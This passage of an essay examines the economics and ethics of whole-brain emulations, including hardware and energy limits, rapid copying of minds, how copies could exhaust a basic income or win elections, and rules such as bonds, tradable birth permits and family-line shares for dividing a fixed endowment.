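Memory makes very slow lives relatively expensive per year of experience, because the hardware has to store the whole brain however slowly the emulation runs. The 350 Rubin chips that could hold 10^14 synapses could in principle do enough arithmetic for a speed-up of 1,400. An emulation running at normal speed would have to pay for all 350 chips while leaving most of their arithmetic units idle. At a speed-up of 1,000, it would spread the price of the same chips over a thousand times more experience. Emulations that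 wanted the most life for their money would therefore have a reason to speed up, and doing so would increase their electricity use per calendar year.

Today's technology could not run an emulated mind a million times faster than a human one at any price. That would take much smaller and more efficient machines. Many brain models advance in steps of a tenth of a millisecond. At a millionfold speed-up, each step would have to finish in a tenth of a nanosecond, less than one tick of a modern chip's clock. Signals between chips would also take too long. A signal takes something like 10 milliseconds to cross a human brain, which at that speed-up becomes 10 nanoseconds. Light travels only three metres in that time, and 250,000 chips fill a large building. At a speed-up of 1,000, light could travel three kilometres in the time available, so the size of the building would hardly matter, though connections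 between chips would still have to be very quick.

### The physical limits of efficiency

Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing information. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit at temperature T releases at least

k × T × ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. A Rubin chip uses about 5 × 10^−13 joules per operation, some 170 million times as much. But multiplying two numbers involves many simple logical steps, most of which discard information in an ordinary computer. If each operation erases 1,000 bits, chips could become about 170,000 times more efficient before they reached the limit.

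At that limit, an emulation that needed 10^15 operations a second would use 0.003 watts at normal speed and about 3,000 watts at a million times normal speed. Eight billion people could then live a million times faster than we do on slightly more energy than the world uses today. But such a large improvement could happen only once. It equals about 17 doublings of efficiency, fewer than the 20 doublings of speed needed to run a million times faster.

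Carlsmith uses Landauer's principle to estimate how much computing a brain could do. A brain running on 20 watts at body temperature can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. He doesn't consider the argument conclusive, but finds it unlikely that matching the brain's performance takes more operations a second than this. If he is right, the brain can't be using every detail included in the most demanding of Sandberg and Bostrom's levels. An ordinary computer might still need more operations than the brain uses to reproduce the same physical process.

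Cold computers need less energy to erase a bit, but on Earth a refrigerator would use at least as much energy as the colder chips saved. In deep space a computer could radiate its heat away without a refrigerator, but the heat a surface radiates falls with the fourth power of its temperature. At 30 kelvin, erasing a bit takes a tenth as much energy as at 300 kelvin, but each square metre of radiator gets rid of only a ten-thousandth as much heat. The same radiator would therefore support a thousandth as much computing, so cold computers suit minds that run slowly and have room for large radiators. Even at 300 kelvin, a square metre radiates only about 460 watts, so a computer in space that used 500 megawatts would need more than a square kilometre of radiator.

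*Reversible computing* could in principle use less energy than Landauer's limit seems to allow. The limit applies only to erasing information, and in 1973 the physicist Charles Bennett showed that a computer can avoid erasing its intermediate results. It keeps them until it has copied out the answer, then runs the calculation backwards to return its memory to the starting state. This takes extra time and memory. The emulation of a person who keeps seeing and hearing new things would also need either ever more memory to store that information or energy to erase some of it.

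Running a mind faster on reversible circuits would also take more energy per year of experience. In the usual designs, the energy each operation wastes rises in proportion to the circuit's speed. If the owner doubles the speed of the same machine, it performs twice as many operations a second and wastes twice as much energy on each, so its power use quadruples and a year of experience takes twice as much energy. The owner could avoid this by buying twice as many circuits and leaving each at its old speed, until the machine became too large for signals to cross it in time.

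## Copying minds and the growth in claimants

A child from an artificial womb would still take about twenty years to grow up, but an emulated adult could be copied as soon as someone had a second computer to run the copy. The original and the copy would start with the same memories, skills and opinions, then lead separate lives. Hanson (1994) concludes in *If Uploads Come First* that the number of emulations could grow as fast as factories could make brains and bodies for them, provided someone paid for these.

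### From one person to eight billion

Suppose one woman becomes an emulation, and she and all her copies copy themselves at regular intervals. Their number doubles each round, so after 33 rounds there are 2^33, or about 8.6 billion, which is more than today's human population. If each copy claims an average person's share of resources, another 13.3 doublings use up a ten-thousandfold reserve.

| Doubling time | Time to eight billion copies | Further time to use up the reserve | What probably stops growth first |
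|---|---|---|---|
| A day | 33 days | 13 days | The supply of idle computers |
| A month | 2 years 9 months | 13 months | How fast factories can build computers and power stations |
| Two years | 66 years | 27 years | Money, laws or a change of mind |

Copying every day is possible only while there are idle computers. Sending the file would take a little over two hours on a 100-gigabit connection, assuming one byte for each of 10^14 synapses. But each mind would need about 350 of today's best chips to hold its memory, so a data centre with 250,000 chips would be full within ten days, with only about 700 copies. The burst of copying would be bigger if emulation arrived late, because more and better computers would be available. Hanson argues against delaying the technology partly because a late transition would be sudden.

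After that, copying slows to the pace at which factories can build new machines. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects an economy of emulations to double every few weeks. He bases this on how long factories take to produce their own mass in goods and on how growth has sped up in the past. The world economy now doubles about every 15 years, according to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*. The economist Bryan Caplan replied on Econlib (2016) that monthly doubling is an extraordinary claim and that Hanson lacks the extraordinary evidence it needs.

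Caplan's doubt matters less for the early doublings. At 500 watts each, the lowest estimate, eight million copies would need about as much power as four of today's largest data centres. Ten more doublings would bring the number to eight billion, and the copies would then use a fifth as much energy as the whole world does now. Doubling every month looks much harder to sustain over that range.

If copies doubled every two years, hardware might never run short in a fast-growing automated economy, and governments would have decades to respond. At the faster rates, governments would get little warning, because 80 million copies, or one percent of today's population, are fewer than seven doublings from eight billion.

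### How copies would exhaust a basic income

Shulman and Bostrom ask what would happen if every one of these minds had the same right to a basic income as a human. Suppose an endowment pays out $800 trillion a year, split equally among all claimants, so that eight billion people each receive $100,000. One of them becomes an emulation, and the number of copies doubles every month. After 33 months, everyone's income has fallen by about half. Seven months later there are 1.1 trillion copies, and each claimant gets about $720 a year. Few people could live on that, but an emulation might if hardware had become very cheap, since its electricity could cost as little as $440 a year. If the endowment's income doubled every 18 months, each claimant's income would fall to $720 a little over two months later.

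Paying according to benefit would be worse for humans. If the money that keeps a person alive for a day could run a digital mind for a year, a government that wanted to do the most good would spend it on the digital mind. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that humans could keep their income only if the law favoured them over minds with at least an equal claim, or restricted copying. They are wary of favouring humans, because people once used similar arguments to defend the oppression of other human groups. A government could justify treating some digital minds differently by pointing to real differences between them and humans, but emulations are too similar to human minds for that argument to apply.

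Shulman and Bostrom defend restrictions on copying with a thought experiment. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, some would make enormous numbers they couldn't support, and welfare systems would soon go bankrupt. Societies would surely limit the practice, for example through bonds or permits. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if such limits would be acceptable for humans, they may be acceptable for digital minds too.

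This is why Bostrom and Shulman expect a universal safety net to need rules on reproduction "in the short run". Firms or governments could also create minds for profit or advantage, without a parent's affection for them.

The argument depends on a copy's stipend being larger than the cost of making and running it. Each copy can then pay for further copies, and growth continues until the stipend no longer covers the cost, which is the Malthusian limit for emulations. If running an emulation costs less than keeping a human body alive, growth stops only after the stipend has fallen below what humans need to live.

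### Wages at the cost of hardware

Copies might also pay for themselves by working. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, describes an economy with the production function

Y = A × L^a × K^b × M^c

Here M is ordinary computers, K is other capital, and L is human workers plus machine minds that can replace them. While computers are expensive, nobody builds machine workers, and wages rise with output per person. Once computers are cheap enough, investors build machine workers until these earn exactly what ordinary computers earn. From then on

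wage = (I − p) × P

where P is the price of computers, p is its yearly rate of change (negative when prices fall) and I is the interest rate. If I and p stay constant, wages fall exactly as fast as computer prices.

In Hanson's example, computer prices halve every two years and output doubles every 18 months, so wages also halve every two years. Because labour's share of output is fixed, the number of workers grows at the rate output grows plus the rate wages fall. Output grows at a continuous rate of 45 percent a year and wages fall at 35 percent, so the number of workers grows at 80 percent a year and doubles about every ten months.

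Humans can still get rich in this economy if they own a fixed fraction of all capital, because their income then grows at 45 percent a year, far faster than their numbers. But if each machine mind also had an equal claim to that fraction, the average portion would halve every two years.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson predicts that wages will fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware once roughly 1,000 people have become emulations. He told Gizmodo that the wage for a job would cover the rent of the hardware, a copy's share of the training costs, and whatever extra it took to get two productive emulations to compete. Most wages would go to the 1,000 most productive "clans", each made up of all the copies of one person. Hanson also cited a projection in which the world economy would start doubling every year or two around 2025. That has not happened, but the mechanism he describes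 for wages doesn't depend on the date.

A more serious problem with his account is that he assumes other AI will be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive, so firms will need human minds. AI has since advanced much faster than emulation. In a fully automated economy, AI could do every job. If it also cost less to run than a model of someone's brain, an emulation's wage could fall below its running costs. Employers would then have no reason to pay for copies, and the money would have to come from people's savings or the endowment.

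### Who would copy themselves, and who would pay

Most people might never copy themselves. Hanson thinks nobody can predict whether emulations would value having copies more or less than people now value having children. He imagines the original keeping the job, the paintings and the spouse while the copy starts from scratch. The copy would remember loving the same spouse, which could put many people off.

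Most people's reluctance to copy themselves would make little difference. If one person in a million were eager to copy, 8,000 people would begin, and they would reach eight billion after 20 doublings. Starting with a single person would take 33. Hanson's prediction about wages requires somewhat more, because there must be too many willing copiers for them to agree among themselves to keep wages up. He states this assumption in a passage from *The Age of Em* quoted by Econlib. A basic income is more vulnerable, because one determined copier could exhaust it alone.

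Selection would also be much faster among copies than among families, because an eager copier's copies all begin exactly as eager as she is, while about 15 percent of Amish children leave the church. Hanson expects the few people willing to work for the lowest wages to become the ancestors of most emulations, especially as investors would seek them out. He also expects selection to favor people who see being switched off after a task as no worse than forgetting what happened at a party. Caplan, in another post for Econlib (2016), thinks Hanson doesn't take this far enough. He argues that if employers choose whom to copy, most emulations should come from the most "robot-like" humans, who work constantly and want almost nothing for themselves.

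Each such person would demand few resources, which would partly offset their numbers. But Bostrom and Shulman warn that an unusually compliant person could copy themselves into an enormous exploited underclass, so each copy's consent would not be a sufficient safeguard.

The effect of selection depends heavily on who pays for the copies. Hanson predicts that people who copy themselves just because they like having copies will become more numerous for a while, then lose out to those who copy only when it brings a good return. That is plausible if copies have to live on their earnings or their family's savings. A stipend for each copy would remove this disadvantage. Even if hardware cost ten times as much as electricity, one stipend of $100,000 could keep about 20 copies running, so the people who copied themselves most freely would also have the fastest-growing incomes. Lenders who would never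 finance a copy against its wages might finance one in return for part of its stipend.

Hanson would rather tax emulations and copies than ban them, and would give the money to people who lost income. He points out that, counted per copy, the tax would oddly take from the poor and give to the relatively rich. Limiting copying directly would require strong global coordination and extensive surveillance.

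### One share, a split share or a full share

The law could treat all the copies of a person as a single claimant, holding one portion of the endowment jointly. It could split that portion among them, as among heirs, so that each owned a part outright. Or it could treat each copy as a new person with a full portion. Copying would increase the total claims on the endowment only in the third case.

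Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person running twice. They hold that two beings that function alike and have the same experiences have the same moral status, however they came to exist, so hurting a copy would be as wrong as hurting the original. But Shulman and Bostrom don't think equal status always requires equal treatment, and they suggest that closely related copies might hold some rights and responsibilities jointly.

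Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, reach a compatible view about AI systems. They start from John Rawls's idea that anyone capable of a sense of justice and a conception of a good life is a full member of society. They argue that an AI with both capacities would be a person, but that a person who could split, merge and restart from a saved state would need different things from society than humans do. Existing principles of justice assume that persons are roughly alike, so recognizing a copy as a person doesn't settle how large its share should be.

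A backup that nobody is running has no needs, and one person could store a million of them cheaply. Any right to a full portion would have to begin when the copy starts to run. Joint ownership handles the usual case well, because a backup that starts after the original's death takes over the income. It works less well if someone starts a 40-year-old backup while the original is alive. A woman of 70 would then have to share her income with a copy of herself at 30, who might want very different things. Backups also make it hard to die permanently, so *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers banning people from restarting copies that objected to being restarted.

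*A copy run for an hour.* Hanson expects such copies to do most of the work in the economy he describes. An income of $100,000 a year is about $11 an hour, so even a full portion would cost little if the endowment paid by the hour. If it paid on a fixed date instead, people would have a reason to create a million copies the night before. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Strange Intelligence*, describes the same trick with a census. But Shulman and Bostrom argue that a mind that could live for centuries but gets only a short life may have an especially strong claim to resources. If so, the copy might be entitled to a lifetime's support. Under joint ownership, the hour counts as part of the original's life, which avoids this problem. That is reasonable unless the copy decides before the hour ends that it wants to go on living.

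*Two copies who separated a century ago* may have different friends, careers and children, and joint ownership would make each depend on a near-stranger's spending. *Persons and their Digital Replicas* uses the work of the philosopher Derek Parfit to ask when a replica could extend someone's personhood without being the same person. A century apart would probably leave little of any such tie, so two full portions seem fairest. But if the law granted full portions to copies who had grown apart, people could run copies faster so that they qualified sooner. At 1,000 times normal speed, a copy would go through a century of experience in 37 days. Counting calendar years would prevent that, but a million copies who waited out the century would all qualify together.

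Of the three rules, splitting has the strongest case when people copy themselves by choice. Schwitzgebel thinks the copy should probably get half of the original's money and equal rights to rescue, health care and legal protection. Unlike a child, who never agrees to the terms of its birth, an exact copy remembers deciding to copy itself and knowing what each of the two would get. Splitting also limits the number of copies, since a portion that can support 20 of them runs out after little more than four doublings. Someone who gave each new copy half of what she had left would keep less than a thousandth of her portion after ten copies.

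The case for splitting one portion among copies is much weaker when the person copied did not consent. Hanson warns that thieves who stole a single copy could turn it into millions of slaves. If the police freed them, splitting the victim's portion would leave the victim and all the copies with almost nothing, while giving each copy a full portion would let any thief drain the endowment.

### Votes for copies

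Copies could win control of a democracy well before they used up its public funds. If each copy had a vote, one person whose copies doubled in number every month would have a majority in a country of 100 million voters after 27 months, when the copies would still be under 2 percent of the world's claimants. Shulman and Bostrom point out that such a majority would control transfer payments and property law. It could therefore give each copy a full share, even if the law had originally required copies to split one.

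One response is to give copies no vote. Bryson (2026), in *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, opposes legal personhood for anything that people can manufacture and quickly replicate. She also holds that nobody can build an artefact that is a human's peer. A successful emulation would be a counterexample, and refusing it a vote would then be hard to justify. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) illustrates the problem with Emma, an imagined AI with a mind much like an ordinary adult's, who has to live under laws and economic arrangements she has no say in.

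Weaker measures mostly delay the problem. Schwitzgebel considers making new copies wait seven years to vote, as immigrants typically wait to apply for citizenship, but still expects political chaos after a few elections. If each person could copy themselves only once a year, numbers could still grow a thousandfold in a decade. *Debatable AI Persons* discusses giving 15 percent of a vote to an AI that might be a person, and notes that large numbers of such AIs could still sway elections. If the number of copies doubles at a steady rate, counting each as 15 percent of a vote delays their majority by less than three doublings.

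Hanson thinks that giving each emulation one vote would work badly, and that weighting votes by speed is feasible but would require intrusive monitoring. With speed weighting, nobody would gain votes by running a thousand slow copies on hardware that could run one fast copy. But anyone who could afford more hardware could still get more votes by running more or faster copies.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people might have to share their voting power with the copies they create, so that making copies would not increase their combined vote. Hanson notes that a large family of copies would have obvious candidates to represent it. Each member of such a family would have very little influence, though, which is harder to accept for a copy who has lived independently for a century than for one made last week.

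The first emulations may instead have too few rights. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), the median expert expected that ten years after the first digital mind, only 30 percent of citizens would support civil rights for such minds beyond basic protection from harm. People might be more generous towards an emulation of someone they knew. A legislature that gave emulations the vote out of sympathy would need to decide at the same time how copies share it, because copies could later become a majority and block the rule.

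## Dividing a fixed endowment among a growing population

A government can reserve a fixed share of the economy for humans and promise each person an equal portion of it. It can maintain that share however many people there are, but each person's portion will shrink if the population grows faster than the endowment. Several writers have concluded that nobody can guarantee each person a good income forever without also limiting how many people draw on the endowment.

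### The common-pool argument

The argument has four premises:

1. The endowment cannot keep growing as fast as a population can.
2. Every new person is entitled to an equal portion of it.
3. A new portion comes out of everyone else's, so parents bear almost none of the cost.
4. Some people would go on having many children under these conditions, and enough of their descendants would do the same.

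If all four are true, portions shrink until the population reaches the Malthusian limit.

Nick Bostrom gave a version of this argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 17*, a reading group's guide to the book, he argues that if humans, emulations or other AIs receive resources from a common pool when they come into existence, their numbers will probably grow until resources run short. This is because selection favours those who reproduce most. Bostrom expects this to happen eventually anyway, but much sooner with software. The shortage can be avoided if newcomers receive their resources from their parents instead.

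If parents provided for their children from their own wealth, this would protect everyone else's income. Families that kept multiplying could still become poor by dividing their fortune into ever smaller parts.

The ecologist Garrett Hardin made the third premise famous in "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968). A herder who adds a cow to a shared pasture gets all the milk, but every herder loses some grass. Each therefore adds cows until the pasture is ruined. Hardin cared more about births than pastures, and *Population Growth and the Governance of Complex Institutions* connects the essay to his long-standing interest in population control. He wrote that if the children of improvident parents starved, the public would have no reason to interfere with family size. Because a welfare state feeds them, he thought, the freedom to have children would ruin everyone. He rejected appeals to conscience,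 arguing that people who respond to them leave fewer descendants, and called for "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon".

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom challenged Hardin in *Governing the Commons* (1990) with cases in which communities had managed shared resources for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a family could send only as many cows to the summer pasture as it could feed through the winter. Ostrom's cases are good evidence that people can agree on limits without a distant government imposing them. But they don't suggest that limits are unnecessary, since Törbel restricted both the number of cows and who counted as a villager.

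Economists make Hardin's point more narrowly. Lee and Miller (1990), in *Population Policy and Externalities to Childbearing*, start from the idea that well-informed couples who care about their own children's future should choose the number of births that is also best for society, unless some of the costs fall on other people. One such cost is what they call "reproductive dilution of collective wealth", which happens when a newborn receives part of a common endowment. *Externalities of Population Change* gives the village commons of poor countries as a case in which children can cost their parents less than they cost society.

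The fourth premise is the most doubtful. Most people now have few children, and groups with large families may not be able to keep them large for centuries. Shulman and Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that turns garden waste into babies avoids this doubt by making reproduction so easy that a few enthusiasts are enough. A machine that produced a baby every five minutes would make about 105,000 a year. A thousand people running one each would produce 105 million a year, four fifths of the world's current annual births.

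Almost everyone would want to restrict these machines, so they accept that the freedom to reproduce depends partly on how easy reproduction is. But people might object mainly because nobody can be a parent to 105,000 infants, and they would probably still object if the owner could pay for all of them. This makes the example weaker support for limits meant only to protect other people's incomes. It also doesn't justify limiting families of three or four.

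### How much the endowment can pay out

Suppose the endowment is a fund worth E that earns a yearly return r, while the population grows at a rate n. If the fund pays out P at the end of a year, E × (1 + r) − P is left. For each person's part of the fund to stay the same size, the whole fund must grow by the factor 1 + n. Setting the two equal gives

P = (r − n) × E

The fund has to reinvest enough of its return to provide for newcomers, and people can spend only the rest. The next table applies this rule to a fund worth $2 million per person with a 5 percent return. The last column shows what happens if the fund instead pays out its whole return every year, starting at $100,000 per person.

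| Population growth per year | Children per woman, with 30-year generations | Income per person that can last | Income per person after 100 years if the fund reinvests nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.4 | $90,000 | $60,700 |
| 3.5% | 6 | $30,000 | $3,200 |
| 6% | 12 | Nothing | $300 |

If the population grows 6 percent a year, the amount in the fund per person falls by almost 1 percent a year, even if the fund pays nothing out. Everyone would have to pay in $20,000 a year to keep that amount constant.

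So a population can grow without making anyone poorer, as long as it grows more slowly than the return and people accept a smaller payout. Olsaretti's *Egalitarian Justice, Population Size and Parents' Responsibility for the Costs of Children* quotes a similar point that the philosopher Bruce Ackerman made in 1980. He imagined a million settlers on a spaceship with a million grains of manna, an all-purpose resource. They may have two million children if they invest well enough to have two million grains when the children grow up. With the fund above and 30 years to prepare, the settlers would reinvest 2.3 percent a year and could each spend about $53,000.

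The rule keeps incomes only constant. If everyone else's income grows by 2 percent a year and claimants want to keep up, the fund must reinvest another 2 percent of its value each year. At 0.5 percent population growth, the first year's payout then falls from $90,000 to $50,000.

Reinvestment is impossible if the endowment is a physically fixed stock, such as an area of land or a set fraction of the Sun's light. Claimants can only divide the yearly yield among more people, so the last column of the table applies however patient they are. Each person's portion halves every 139 years if the population grows 0.5 percent a year, every 20 years at 3.5 percent and every 12 years at 6 percent. Rising prices can hide this decline. If land becomes 5 percent more expensive each year because more people want it, the fund's accounts will show a 5 percent return, but the fund will have no more land to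 hand out.

A cap on greenhouse gas emissions is a fixed stock of this kind, because a larger population has to share the same permitted total. Bohn and Stuart (2010), in *Population under a Cap on Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, calculate that the harm an additional birth does to other people under such a cap is about 20 percent of income. They also find that population growth under a cap is self-limiting, because it lowers incomes and people then have fewer children. The same effect could slow the decline in each person's share of an endowment. But lottery winners' family sizes barely respond to money, so shares might have to fall a long way before births did. Births would fall last among people who wanted large families whatever their income.

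### Dividing by person or by family

The rule for dividing the endowment determines who pays for a child. Suppose a million people each receive $100,000 a year, and one couple has a baby who is entitled to as much as anyone else.

| Rule | Who pays for the baby |
|---|---|
| Equal portions, recalculated every year | All million claimants, about 10 cents a year each |
| A fixed portion for each family line | The family, whose three members now live on about $67,000 each |
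| A bond | The parents, about $2 million in advance |
| Tradable birth permits | The parents, at whatever price permits sell for |
| A closed list of founding claimants | The baby, who gets no portion, or whoever supports it |

Equal portions are the simplest rule and treat every child alike. They work well while births stay near or below replacement, and at today's birth rates in rich countries everyone's portion would slowly rise. However, the couple's household gains $100,000 a year while the parents lose 20 cents, so the rule does nothing to discourage very large families. One participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 17* notes that many people think those without capital should receive some, but also reject a future in which an enormous population lives barely tolerable lives. These views are in tension because a society that keeps moving wealth from groups with few children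 to groups with many will eventually reach that future.

A world endowment could avoid part of this problem by giving each country a fixed share. Olsaretti describes an argument by John Rawls about two countries that start with the same wealth and population. One adopts policies that lead to small families and becomes richer, while the other has large families and becomes poorer per head. Rawls thinks it would be unfair to make the first country subsidize the second. With fixed national shares, a government could not increase its country's income by producing extra citizens in artificial wombs. But people within each country would still share a common pool, and the children of the poorer country would have had no say in the policies that affected its wealth.

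Dividing by family line applies the same idea to individuals. Everyone alive at the start receives one portion, which their descendants inherit in equal parts. A couple with two children passes on a full portion to each. If couples in one family always have four children, the portions halve each generation, and after ten generations, or about 300 years, $100,000 a year falls to $98. In a family where couples always have one child, the portion doubles each generation, and the heir after ten generations receives $102 million a year.

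The rule achieves its aim of protecting the small family from losses caused by the large family's choices. But the great-grandchildren in the large family did not choose their ancestors, and within 150 years they would each have about $3,000 a year. The endowment would still exist, but it would no longer guarantee anyone an income. Inheritance by family line also lets people transfer and accumulate their holdings. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* argues that a universal basic capital should allow neither, because otherwise the scheme would stop reducing inequality.

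Two details of the rule would matter a great deal. The first is whether the law divides a line's income by branch or equally among all living descendants. Under equal division, a woman who has ten children reduces her cousins' incomes as well as her own children's, so the common-pool problem reappears inside the family. The second is when children inherit. If people stop ageing, parents may live for a thousand years and leave nothing until they die, so the law would have to make them hand over part of their portion when a child is born or grows up. For emulations, the rule would split one person's portion among all their copies.

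### Bonds

Shulman and Bostrom suggest requiring prospective parents to post a bond large enough to meet their children's needs. At a 5 percent return, a child needs a $2 million bond to receive the same $100,000 a year as everyone else, and this equals the fund's value per person. Because each newcomer adds a full share to the fund, it can pay out its whole return without reducing anyone else's income, however fast the population grows.

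The child's lifespan makes little difference to the size of the bond. A bond that paid $100,000 a year for 80 years would have to be $1.96 million, only 2 percent less than one that paid forever. The bond also looks more affordable than it would today, because the parents have stipends too. A couple who lived on half of their joint $200,000 a year and invested the rest at 5 percent would have $2 million after a little over 14 years. If they didn't age, they could pay for about seven children a century without taking anything from anyone else.

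This works only while there is something productive to invest in. When the endowment is a fixed stock, parents cannot use their savings to create more land or sunlight, so they have to buy the child's portion from another claimant or give up some of their own. Large families would then become poorer, as they would under division by family line.

A bond also leaves either the child or the public bearing the risk of poor returns. If returns fell from 5 to 2.5 percent, a $2 million bond would pay only half the promised stipend. The bond's most serious weakness is that people can have children without posting one. John Stuart Mill defends a rule with the same weakness in a passage of *On Liberty* that Olsaretti quotes. He argues that the state may forbid couples to marry unless they can show that they have the means to support a family, but couples can have children without marrying.

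### Tradable permits

In 1964 the economist Kenneth Boulding proposed a market in licences to have children. *Population Policy through Tradable Procreation Entitlements* (de la Croix and Gosseries, 2006) quotes his plan at length. Each girl would receive certificates for 2.2 children, or whatever number kept the population steady. The certificates would be divided into units of a tenth of a child, which he called the "deci-child", and a woman with ten units could have one legal child. Boulding expected "the rich and the philoprogenitive" to buy units from the poor, nuns and maiden aunts. He thought this would even out incomes over time, because the rich would spend their money on children and the poor would be paid for having fewer.

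Permits protect the endowment by directly limiting the number of claimants. The buyer's money goes to the seller, and the child still draws an ordinary portion from the common fund. At present a permit would be worth almost nothing. In a country where women average 1.6 children, about a quarter of the permits would go unused if each woman received enough for 2.1. Boulding considered a price of zero ideal, since everyone could then have the children they wanted at no extra cost. A government could therefore introduce permits long before they restricted anyone, and a rising price would be an early sign of growing demand for children.

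Later writers tried to fix problems with the plan. David Heer pointed out in 1975 that it controls only births, while population also depends on deaths and migration. He wanted the government to be able to buy and retire permits to correct for changes in deaths and migration and to offset unlicensed births. He also proposed paying interest to people who lent their permits to the government until they were 35, which would encourage them to have children later. A mother whose child died before 18 would get enough permits to have another. Herman Daly preferred to issue permits at birth and let people bequeath them, so that if a girl died young, her parents could use or sell hers.

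Tradable permits could let the rich buy up the right to have children, which is the obvious objection to them. De la Croix and Gosseries found that the price determines whether this happens and how trading affects incomes. In their model, parents choose how many children to have and how much to spend on educating each. Parents on low wages give up less pay for each hour of childcare, so without permits they have more children than parents on high wages. If permits are cheap, this remains true, and the poor buy permits from the rich. If permits are expensive, they take so much of a poor family's income that the poor have fewer children than the rich and, as Boulding expected, sell permits to them.

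They also fitted the model to data from 158 countries, treating each country as a household that could trade permits with the others. With a modest target, which lowered average fertility from about 2.8 to 2.4 children per woman, permits were cheap and trade moved money from poor countries to rich ones. A target of 2.0 raised the permit price enough to move money the other way. Both transfers were tiny, at most about 0.05 percent of GDP. Poor countries gained more if each country received permits in proportion to its existing fertility, because they started with more permits to sell.

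Much of this reasoning would no longer apply without wages. In the model, poor parents have more children because they give up less in wages to raise them, and after full automation nobody would earn wages. Richer people would probably be the main buyers at any price, so trade would move money to the poor, but it would also mean that the rich had a larger share of the children.

Selection would put growing pressure on a permit system. If the desire for a large family is partly heritable, it would spread even if permits kept it from increasing the population, because the people who most want children would buy the most permits. After many generations, most people might want four children and have permits for two. Permits would then be very expensive, and a majority of voters might support raising the limit.

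Permits also cannot prevent unlicensed births. De la Croix and Gosseries assume fines high enough to deter everyone, and note that such fines must not affect the children, who aren't responsible for their parents' offence. That is difficult when a family shares one budget. If the government instead bought permits to offset unlicensed births, as Heer suggested, taxpayers would pay for them.

### A closed list

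The strictest rule divides the endowment only among people alive on a certain date, so later births cannot reduce their shares. The date would have to be in the past when the government announced it, or people would hurry to have children before the deadline. De la Croix and Gosseries recommend a similar precaution for permits based on existing fertility, so that countries cannot raise their birth rates to get more permits.

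If people continue to age, limiting ownership to a closed list of founders solves the problem for about a century. As founders die, the survivors' portions grow, until the last few own the entire endowment. After they die, it has no owners. If founders can instead leave their portions to their children, the endowment is divided by family line.

If ageing stopped and founders faced a one-in-a-thousand risk of a fatal accident each year, 74 percent of them would still be alive after 300 years. If the population had meanwhile grown by 1 percent a year, they would make up less than 4 percent of it and would own everything set aside for humans. Everyone else would depend on gifts or on property of their own, only because they were born too late to be on the list of owners. In a democracy, this majority of 96 percent would probably vote to reopen the list.

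### Whether parents or everyone should pay

Most egalitarian philosophers assume that society should share the cost of children. Olsaretti separates the cost of care, which covers what children need while they grow up, from the cost of added members, which covers everything justice entitles them to as adults. For the endowment, the cost of added members is much larger.

Ackerman, Eric Rakowski, and Paula Casal and Andrew Williams have defended versions of the opposite view, that when children leave other people worse off overall, the parents should bear the loss. Casal and Williams named this view Parental Provision. Rakowski argues that a child's arrival isn't bad luck that everyone should share, because particular people decide to have the child.

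Hillel Steiner and Peter Vallentyne illustrate the view with two people who have 30 units of resources each. If one of them uses up 20 of his, he can't demand half of the remaining 40. Steiner and Vallentyne think he has no better claim if he instead creates a third person and asks for all 60 units to be divided equally. Olsaretti works out both possibilities. If everyone shares the cost, each of the three gets 20, and each of four gets 15 once there is a grandchild. If parents pay, the childless person keeps 30 throughout, the parent gives 30 to the child, and the child later gives 30 to the grandchild. (She simplifies by giving each child one parent.)

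Olsaretti rejects Parental Provision for two reasons. First, it implies that, ideally, people can claim a fair share only from their own parents, so fellow citizens would not owe one another fair shares. Second, it implies that childless people owe nothing to future generations. An environmentalist who used the view to condemn large families would therefore have to accept that childless people may consume as much of the planet as they like.

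Her other reason is that the example treats resources as simply there to be divided, when most of what people share comes from cooperation that depends on each generation raising the next. A childless person who complains that a neighbour has too many children usually lives partly on the work of other people's children. They may wish the neighbour had benefited them more, but Olsaretti thinks they have no right to that benefit.

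This second objection is strong today but would be much weaker after full automation. If machines produce nearly everything, there is an endowment of capital or sunlight to divide, and another child adds a claimant without adding a worker. Full automation would also weaken the usual arguments for sharing the costs of raising children. One is that children are public goods, since everyone benefits from future workers and taxpayers. Olsaretti (2013), in *Children as Public Goods?*, prefers an argument based on what she calls socialized goods. A universal pension system, for instance, spreads what children will produce over everyone, so it is fair to spread the costs of raising them too. Neither argument justifies much cost-sharing once machines fund the pensions.

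New people would still be valuable as friends, neighbours and artists, and most people would probably not want humanity to die out, but neither of these reasons for having children requires unlimited births. Shields (2025) argues in *Children as Public Goods* that if non-parents owe something because children are public goods, they owe only what is necessary to produce that good. On this principle, they might have to contribute towards keeping the population steady but not towards increasing it tenfold.

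Olsaretti's first objection applies no matter who does the work. People may think that members of a society should share good and bad fortune, including the fortune of being born into a large family. Her point about childless people using up the planet can be answered in practice, at least within the endowment, by a rule that lets all claimants spend only the lasting payout. This would protect future generations whether or not a claimant had children.

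A third view, defended by Patrick Tomlin, is that children may owe part of the cost of their upbringing because they benefit from it. Under an endowment, they could repay it through a lower stipend. Magnusson (2018), in *Parental Justice and the Kids Pay View*, objects that people generally don't owe anything for essential help from someone who is responsible for their needing it. Parents cause their children to need food and care by creating them. If he is right, a newcomer's stipend should not be lower merely because raising them was expensive.

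### Children whose parents cannot pay

Any rule that makes parents pay for their children must cover cases where parents can't or won't. These children need as much as any others and have done nothing wrong. Olsaretti points out that defenders of Parental Provision can still say that everyone must help when parents fail, which is unfair to non-parents but less unfair than leaving children in poverty.

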